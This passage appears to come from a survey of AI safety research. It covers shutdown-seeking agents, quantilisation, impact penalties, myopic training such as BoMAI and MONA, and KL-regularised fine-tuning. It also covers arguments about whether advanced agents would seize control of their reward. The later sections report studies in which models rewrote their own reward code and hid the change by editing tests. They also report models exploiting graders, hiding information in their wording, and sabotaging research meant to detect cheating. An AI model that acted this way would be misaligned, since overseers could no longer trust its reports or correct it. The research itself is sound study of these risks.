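Thornley and Nayebi both try to stop the agent from wanting to stay on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, 2025) goes further and proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The agent would do useful work in order to be shut down, for example because its owner switches it off when the work is finished. It would have no reason to protect itself or to gather resources for a long future.

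An ordinary reward could produce a similar agent. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that an AIXI-like agent with only negative rewards prefers its own end. If the vacuum cleaner gets −1 at every step and γ is 0.9, running forever is worth −9, while stopping after one step is worth −0.9. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 is enough to turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks its own end.

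Designers could use this as a tripwire by putting the off switch where only a dangerously capable agent could reach it, such as behind strong computer security. A weaker agent would keep working, since good work makes its rewards less negative. An agent that learned to break the security would switch itself off, and its developers would learn what it could do before it did anything worse.

Martin and colleagues' agent shuts down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) criticizes this design because an agent that can reach its switch too easily is useless. But if only people can reach the switch, the agent has a reason to provoke them into using it. Thornley and colleagues point out that an advanced agent could hasten its shutdown by behaving badly on purpose.

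Whether it does so depends on which route to shutdown is quickest. Suppose the agent gets −1 at every step, and its owner will switch it off after a job that takes 20 steps. If it could frighten the owner into switching it off after three steps, it would do that instead. The designers therefore have to make honest work the easiest way to reach shutdown, which gets harder as the agent gets better at frightening people. The tripwire has the same weakness, because a capable agent might find it easier to threaten the developers than to break their security.

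Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can survive this objection. One point in its favour is that people can easily end the danger by switching the agent off, which also gives it what it wanted, whereas an agent that wants to stay on has to defeat them. A shutdown-seeking agent might therefore need only to show that it could do harm. But it may do real damage if that is more convincing or if people are slow to react. And if it expected people to switch it back on, it might try to make that impossible before it shut down. Shutdown-seeking works better as a warning system for a test environment than as the goal of an agent with access to the outside world.

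### Asking less of the agent

Thorstad questions whether designers need any of these unusual preferences. His version of the shutdown problem differs from Thornley's in three ways: it applies only in specified circumstances, it replaces the button with any request to shut down, and it allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown. He concentrates on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because his subject is the argument that AI could cause one. In those circumstances, the agent must shut down when asked and must not try to prevent the request.

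Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem doesn't show that this is hard, because the agent in it hasn't received a request. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. A request can also change what an agent believes. As in the off-switch game, an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be disastrous. An agent that cares at all about what people want also has a reason not to defy them, so it no longer meets the theorem's condition that it not care whether it has tampered with the button. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from the theorem must also show that agents will be badly mistaken about what people want, or nearly indifferent to it, even after an emphatic warning.

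He makes a similar objection to a theorem in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The theorem concerns an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or go to a state that it can revisit indefinitely. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the rewards of the two states produces one that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. Both functions fit the training equally well, since training never reached either state. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any function that fits, it is unlikely to choose shutdown, and the more states it can revisit, the less likely it is to do so.

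Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even though it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour them in unfamiliar situations. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show how reliably models generalise when a request conflicts with a task they have nearly finished.

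Thorstad also argues that POST-agents have a high "safety tax", meaning they perform worse in exchange for being safer. A neutral agent presses a button only half the time, even if pressing it lets the agent collect a thousand coins instead of two. The usefulness score does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that lasted equally long. Thorstad likens the agent to somebody who refuses to pay tax because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

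Thornley considered a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. The POST-agent doesn't prefer a long life to a short one, so refusing to pay is not a mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but the user may still lose out. If a crash counts as a shutdown, for example, a neutral agent won't spend $1 of its user's money to prevent a crash that would cost the user $100.

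If Thorstad is right, then before accepting losses of this kind, developers should test how agents respond to urgent, well-explained requests and include many such requests in training. An agent that sought its own shutdown in a crisis would also be acceptable, since his version of the problem no longer forbids it. But his version requires less than most operators want. An agent that ignored an order to stop deleting a company's files could satisfy it, because losing the files is not an existential catastrophe.

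His argument also depends on agents treating human warnings as evidence or caring to some degree about what humans want. Carey's robot with a wrong sign in its code did neither, at least where it mattered, and Thornley designed POST for agents whose goals have gone wrong in that way. The two philosophers disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce such an agent, which is an empirical question that these theorems can't settle.

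## Can an agent be made safer by limiting how hard or how far it optimises?

Thornley designed POST for agents that have learned the wrong goal. Designers could also leave such a goal in place and limit how strongly the agent pursues it, since a flawed reward often does little harm until an agent optimises it to an extreme. They can have the agent choose partly at random, penalise it for changing the world, stop it planning far ahead, or keep its behaviour close to that of people they trust.

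### Choosing at random from the good actions

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed random choice in 2015 under the name *quantilisation*. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, an agent that maximises profit will crash it.

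A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted person would take each action. It ranks the actions by utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under D. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. With q at 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the person might do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) splits any leftover probability among actions tied at the cut-off, in proportion to D. When q is 1, the agent imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the person might do.

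This procedure makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = E_D[c] / q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks a. Choosing from the best 10% therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans a careful trader might choose would crash the market and do $1 billion of damage. The trader's expected harm is $10,000. In the worst case, the harmful plans are all among the most profitable 10%, so the quantiliser causes a crash one time in 10,000, for an expected harm of $100,000. A maximiser might cause one every time. The quantiliser limits the expected harm without knowing which plans are harmful.

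The bound gets much weaker if the agent makes a series of separate choices. After ten choices, each from the best 10%, a sequence of actions can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D. To keep the factor at 10, the agent has to choose a whole plan at once, so designers need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption that an action's unmeasured effects are never beneficial. It divides the true reward into an explicit part, which the agent maximises, and an implicit part, which the designers left out. Human demonstrations lose at most k of the implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantiliser loses at most k/q of it, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. But if an action can also do up to c of unmeasured good, the maximum loss grows by (1/q − 1) × c.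 With k and c both 1 and q at 0.1, it rises from 10 to 19. The loss can be larger because the demonstrations may include a few disastrous actions whose harm is offset by many helpful ones, and the quantiliser may select the disastrous ones. If the unmeasured good has no limit, the quantiliser has no guarantee and imitation is the safest choice.

Carey also tested quantilisers trained on human play in three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the ordinary learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the ordinary learners in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The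 theory gave them a guarantee only in pinball.

### A guarantee for corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues proved a related result for an agent whose reward may be false, like the robot in the shower. Their quantiliser is the randomising agent from the grid experiments, which picks a state with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose a fraction f of all states are corrupt and at least a fraction 1 − δ pass the threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and is really worth 0. The agent still picks a sound state with probability at least 1 − f/(1 − δ), so its expected true reward per step is at least

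δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which limits the average regret to 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt (f = 0.001), the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. In the same kind of environment, an agent that settles on a single favourite state can have a regret close to 1.

This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the grid experiments, one tile in 25 was corrupt, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold the quantiliser did well with four good tiles, but with one good tile it earned an average true reward of only 0.049.

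It also matters what the agent randomises over. If a hundred routes lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that picks a route at random will nearly always end up in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose at random among the states that supply the reward. They extended the method to environments where the agent can't stay in one place, but the extended version needs too much data and computation to be practical. They expect quantilisation to work well in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent could accept the lower score and choose at random among many ways to win.

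### What the base distribution has to supply

Best-of-N sampling, a common method for language models, is closely related to quantilisation. The model writes N answers and a learned reward function picks the best. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so taking the best of 10 has the same limit on harm as choosing from the top 10%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates how slowly the benefit grows. If the true quality of the answers follows a normal distribution, even a perfect judge's pick is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical answer. That is about 2.1 for 10 answers and 3.7 for 1,000. Going from 10 to 1,000 therefore less than doubles the limit on the benefit but allows up to a hundred times as much harm.

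*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This assumes that most of the heap is sound, and it is unclear where designers would get a distribution of actions they could trust that much. They also have to choose q, the top fraction of that distribution from which the agent samples. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, and the agent may then fail suddenly. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilisers.

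### Penalising side effects

Designers without a trusted distribution can instead penalise the agent for its effects on the world, which is the fourth of Nayebi's ordered objectives. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed subtracting a penalty for impact from the agent's utility. The penalty measures how much the world differs from how it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on. An agent with a carelessly specified goal, such as making paperclips, would then make a few paperclips and leave everything else much as it was.

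Limiting an agent's impact is a problem when people want it to have a large effect, as they often do. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a laser that could destroy an asteroid approaching Earth if aimed correctly. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each plans as if the other's answer will be wrong, so it expects the laser to miss whatever it says, and giving the right answer seems to have little impact. Both then give the right answer, and the laser destroys the asteroid. To use this method, designers need to know beforehand that the combined effect will be good.

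*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes comparing the agent's situation with a baseline and penalising the agent for every state that has become harder to reach. Suppose a robot's world has 100 possible states, half of which contain an unbroken vase. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those 50 states, so the penalty is 0.5 times a weight the designers choose. If it only moves the vase, the penalty is small because it can move the vase back.

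The result depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people make. In one test, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it puts the vase back, because the vase would otherwise have broken |
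| The world if the agent did nothing at this step | The agent can overlook delayed effects, unless it also predicts what would happen later |

In their small grid worlds, relative reachability with the third baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. But doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. A self-driving car on a motorway would crash if it stopped steering, so comparing its actions with doing nothing would make nearly anything look acceptable, or penalise the car for keeping its passengers alive.

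Attainable utility preservation measures impact by how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Up to a scaling factor, the agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue an additional goal i from then on, the average is over all such goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three additional goals, each worth 5 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a machine changes these values to 2, 5 and 2, for an average change of 2. Disabling the off switch changes them to 8, 9 and 7, for an average change of 3. If λ is 1 and each action brings a reward of 1, the agent does neither. The formula penalises gains as well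 as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power.

Designers don't need to know which additional goals matter. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals made agents in small grids cautious without stopping them from doing their tasks. A follow-up with Neale Ratzlaff, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which patterns grow and spread. With only one randomly generated additional goal, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects.

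These results are encouraging for such an uninformed penalty, but most of the damage in these environments is physical. A household robot that read its owner's diary would hardly change what it could do afterwards, so the penalty might not discourage snooping. Designers also have to choose λ, because the agent does nothing if it is too high, and a large reward can still outweigh the penalty for serious damage if it is too low.

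### Planning only to the end of the episode

An agent that optimises only for the near future has less to gain from power, since power usually takes time to acquire and use. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its reward only for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step brings a reward of 0.

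Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.5 at each. If it persuades the operator to leave after step 5, it loses the 7.5 it expected from the remaining 15 steps. Nothing the operator then does outside can affect that episode's rewards, so taking over the world would be useless to this agent, even if it could see how to do it.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. It asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and the probability of asking falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, since it would learn everything its observations could teach it.

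The causal diagram of this arrangement has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximises. But the agent plans with its own model of the world, which might contain such a path. For example, the model might treat the reward as the number in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the agent's experience. Under the memory hypothesis, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore point out that a diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

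They address this through the agent's starting beliefs. Each hypothesis is a program with a limited memory for use during an episode and an unlimited one for use only between episodes. If the limited memory has ℓ cells, the hypothesis's starting weight includes a factor of β to the power ℓ, where β is below 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight to about a thousandth of its value. A program needs fewer cells if it treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and in a sealed room this loses no accuracy. A program in which outside events affect the present reward has to simulate them during the episode, which presumably takes more cells.

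The safety proof turns that presumption into an assumption. It requires that:

- the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses;
- any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the agent can raise its present reward by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true one; and
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses then approaches 1.

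Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on the second assumption in a public leaderboard, where successful agents for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks, from 20 units for a car on a hill to 1,600 for a walking robot on rough ground. They describe this evidence as preliminary. It is also indirect, because it compares different environments, while the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room.

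The theorem also holds only eventually, so it doesn't cover the agent's earlier behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less so for one trained on a large part of the internet.

The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can avoid the damage by leaving and doing nothing. A more ordinary problem is that the agent benefits from giving convincing answers even if they are wrong. They suggest putting two such agents in the room to debate each other. They concede that BoMAI itself would need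 far too much computation to build.

### Letting the overseer look ahead

A short horizon normally makes an agent less useful, because the benefits of many good actions come late. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to avoid this in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) by having an overseer look ahead instead of the agent, as in the decoupled approval experiments. The overseer scores each action by how useful it seems likely to be in the long run, and training makes the agent maximise only the score for its present action.

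Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The program passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are weak. An overseer scores the thorough tests 0.8 and the weak ones 0.5.

| | Overseer's approval of the tests | Later reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
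| Feeble tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the total, so it learns to write weak tests even though it receives the overseer's scores. Under MONA, only the approval column affects how the model learns to write tests, so it writes thorough ones. The overseer only has to prefer better tests, and doesn't have to notice that weak tests are a way to earn more reward later.

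Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with language models, and ordinary training did lead to tests that were too easy. In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application for its own later use and was supposed to leave out a sensitive detail about the applicant. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the detail in the wording, because using it brought more reward. In the third, an agent in a grid world blocked a camera so that it could collect rewards for pushing extra boxes into a hole. MONA prevented all three behaviours.

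MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, which may be a long piece of work. It also can't teach the agent a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. If developers tried to fix that by basing approval on how each action eventually turned out, they would restore the incentive to set up later rewards. The method therefore suits tasks where a person can recognise a sensible next step before seeing the result.

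### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty when the model departs from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / β(a) ),

where π is the new policy and β the base. If the base takes some action one time in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 always stays within about 2.3 nats of its base distribution. If the base policy never takes an action, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite. A cap on the KL divergence therefore rules out everything that the base policy rules out.

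Some other measures are much less safe. For example, a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance would let the agent move 10% of its probability onto an action that the base policy never takes. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

They also show that the KL divergence can fail when the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose people never delete a certain database, but an imitator trained on limited data gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. An agent that deletes the database 0.5% of the time has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people. A quantiliser with a learned base distribution has the same weakness, since it limits harm only relative to what the imitator would do.

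The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and change it so that they act as before until some new event happens, then start maximising the agent's reward.
2. This takes only a little extra code if the event and the reward are simple to describe. With 20 extra bits, the changed hypothesis has at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the original.
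3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can reduce that ratio.
4. When the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising its reward for a total divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

The people in the training data may never have behaved this way, but the imitator can't rule out that they would in a situation it has never seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that would be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

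They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. One copy played a student, and a second, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, played a teacher that earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation, a stricter limit than the usual penalty for each token (a word or part of a word).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Starting the silence used most of the budget, but continuing it used very little because the imitator then predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably. That budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives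 no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence, because behaviour can change completely even when the average per token is low.

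The experiment shows that a trained network can give simple but unnatural behaviour, such as silence, enough probability for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple in general. Cohen and colleagues didn't test that, and they say the systems available at the time were too weak to show the full failure.

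Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. In this example, the imitator has two hypotheses about what an assistant's owner would do with an old file.

| | Keep it | Archive it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
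| Hypothesis A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true description of the owner is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the owner would. A policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the owner, so it can't do anything that the owner would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

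A large enough set keeps the true description with high probability, but a larger set contains more disagreement, so the agent asks for help more often. Its requests become rarer over time, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, even over an unlimited number of steps. Agents limited in this way may also miss good strategies that no person would think of, so Cohen and colleagues promise only "decently-superhuman" performance.

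Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

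## Do trained neural networks behave like the agents in the proofs?

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for an ideal Bayesian imitator but tested it on Mixtral-8x7B, a very different kind of system. Most results in this literature leave a similar gap between the agent in the proof and a trained network. The proofs usually assume an agent has an explicit objective, chooses the plan that scores best on it, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also tend to assume the environment can affect the agent only through its observations. A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no part of it has to specify a goal.

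Everitt and Hutter expect very capable agents to resemble the ideal Bayesian agent, but they caution against applying the results too literally to neural networks. In their rough comparison, each effectively different setting of a network's parameters counts as a hypothesis. There are at most countably many such settings because the network's output usually changes smoothly with its parameters. The network favours some settings over others, which works loosely like a prior over the hypotheses.

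In their 2019 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues address only *outer alignment*, which concerns whether the training process rewards the right thing, and not *inner alignment*, which concerns whether the trained network pursues what the process rewards. They also model an agent that keeps learning in the environment where its reward is computed, whereas developers often collect data first and train on it afterwards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to that case in some form, but leave the details for later work.

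### The case that an advanced agent would seize its reward

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a much stronger claim in 2022, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would probably take control of whatever delivers its reward, with catastrophic results for people.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The number on the box is always right, so nobody has written a bad reward function. But the agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well:

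- the *distal* explanation, that the reward is the number on the box; and
- the *proximal* explanation, that the reward is the number the camera sees.

The argument then needs six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test if the information is worth the trouble.
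3. It isn't overwhelmingly biased towards the distal explanation from the start.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an agent with many available actions couldn't do something, it probably can. This includes taking lasting control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

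Suppose the agent gives the proximal explanation a probability of 10%, and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step. If the proximal explanation is true, the agent could get 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees. Testing the explanation takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40, far more than the 0.6 given up. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.1 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.16, which is less than 0.6, so the agent doesn't run the test. A short planning horizon therefore undermines the fourth premise.

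If the agent runs the test, its reward will match the paper, because the computer receives whatever the camera captures. The agent then does best by making sure nobody ever removes the paper. Cohen thinks that besides guarding the camera, it would keep directing resources to its own protection, even against comets, because raising the chance of keeping its reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would still be an improvement.

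Cohen accepts that the premises can fail. A chess program, for example, would probably violate the third. The hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell that records the result. If the program gave the second hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, it would never use a move to test it. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on the recorded result adds little complexity. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second premise, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

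One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count. Designers could cover the box themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe a slightly longer version of the proximal explanation, that the reward is the number the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Many such tricks together might make that explanation complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and he would like someone to test this.

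A similar ambiguity remains if the agent learns from observations of human behaviour instead of a reward. An agent that watches recordings of people might conclude that they act to improve their lives, or that they act so that recordings of human-like actions will reach its computer. If it believed the second explanation, it would take over the computer and supply the recordings itself. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this explanation than the one about the camera.

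### What reward does to a network

Alexander Turner, who helped design attainable utility preservation, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network without normally becoming its goal. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. In the simplest version, the network takes action a after history h, receives reward R, and changes its parameters in proportion to

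R × ∇log π(a | h).

The second factor is the change to the parameters that makes action a more likely after h. The reward only determines how far the parameters move. The formula doesn't require the network to predict its reward or have a concept of reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that produced the action, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training has never strengthened button-pressing. A more intelligent version might realise that it could press the button, but also that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish, so it would have a reason not to. The realistic agent of 2016 refuses to rewrite its utility function for the same reason.

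One objection is that training selects networks that get high rewards, so it should eventually produce networks that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for networks that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the training environment, the agent may learn to seek red things. He agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doubts that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve.

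Experiments on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, support part of this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the rewarded coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to pursue something that coincided with reward during training, rather than the coin or the reward itself.

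Cohen replies that such an agent isn't very advanced. He says a better one would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, see whether it got a reward, and adjust. He concedes that this may be impossible in some of the experiments, because the agent no longer sees its reward after training, but he thinks agents that can't see their reward will be of limited use.

His main reply concerns tasks in which an agent must discover its goal as it works. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, so it has to treat something it observes as evidence about its goal. It could then gain by interfering with that observation. A chatbot that had learned to seek remarks like "perfect, that's great" might likewise interfere with what its microphone picks up, even if it had no concept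 of reward.

The two sides also disagree about evolution, which selected people for having many descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner takes this as evidence that selection for something doesn't produce agents that pursue it. Cohen thinks evolution is a slow and crude method that responds only to what has actually happened. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to change human instincts. A training algorithm with a model of the world could present an agent with imagined situations of this kind and correct its behaviour before they arose.

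Both sides accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but they disagree about whether it would treat the reward as evidence of what it should pursue. In Cohen's terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" firmly believes that reward comes from winning at chess. On the same terms, Turner's rubbish robot has an overwhelming bias towards the distal explanation, so the third premise fails. Cohen thinks so strong a bias is unlikely in an agent that acts widely in the real world, while Turner expects reward to be at most a secondary motive for most trained agents. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner about a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms make reward the optimization target.

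Cohen's argument is stronger for an agent that receives feedback throughout its working life and must keep learning new goals than for a network whose parameters are fixed after training, unless that network treats test results or users' comments as feedback. Turner's argument depends on what the agent tries during training. Suppose pressing the button brings a reward of 10, putting away rubbish brings 1, and the robot presses the button by accident once in 1,000 steps. The average update then makes pressing more likely, slowly at first and then faster. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The agents in DoorKey and REALab had no such protection, and most of them learned to tamper.

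### Language models that exploit their graders

A language model may have been trained on text about reward and grading before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this, and that reinforcement learning might strengthen a model's existing thoughts about reward.

In an early test, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not seen in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to cheat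 on the earlier tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

By 2025, researchers could find cheating without a special series of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought this was largely because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. The scores in these evaluations were not used to train o3, so it was applying habits or aims it had learned earlier.

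*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end the program early with a signal that the tests counted as success. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings. When they asked it to help with research on detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

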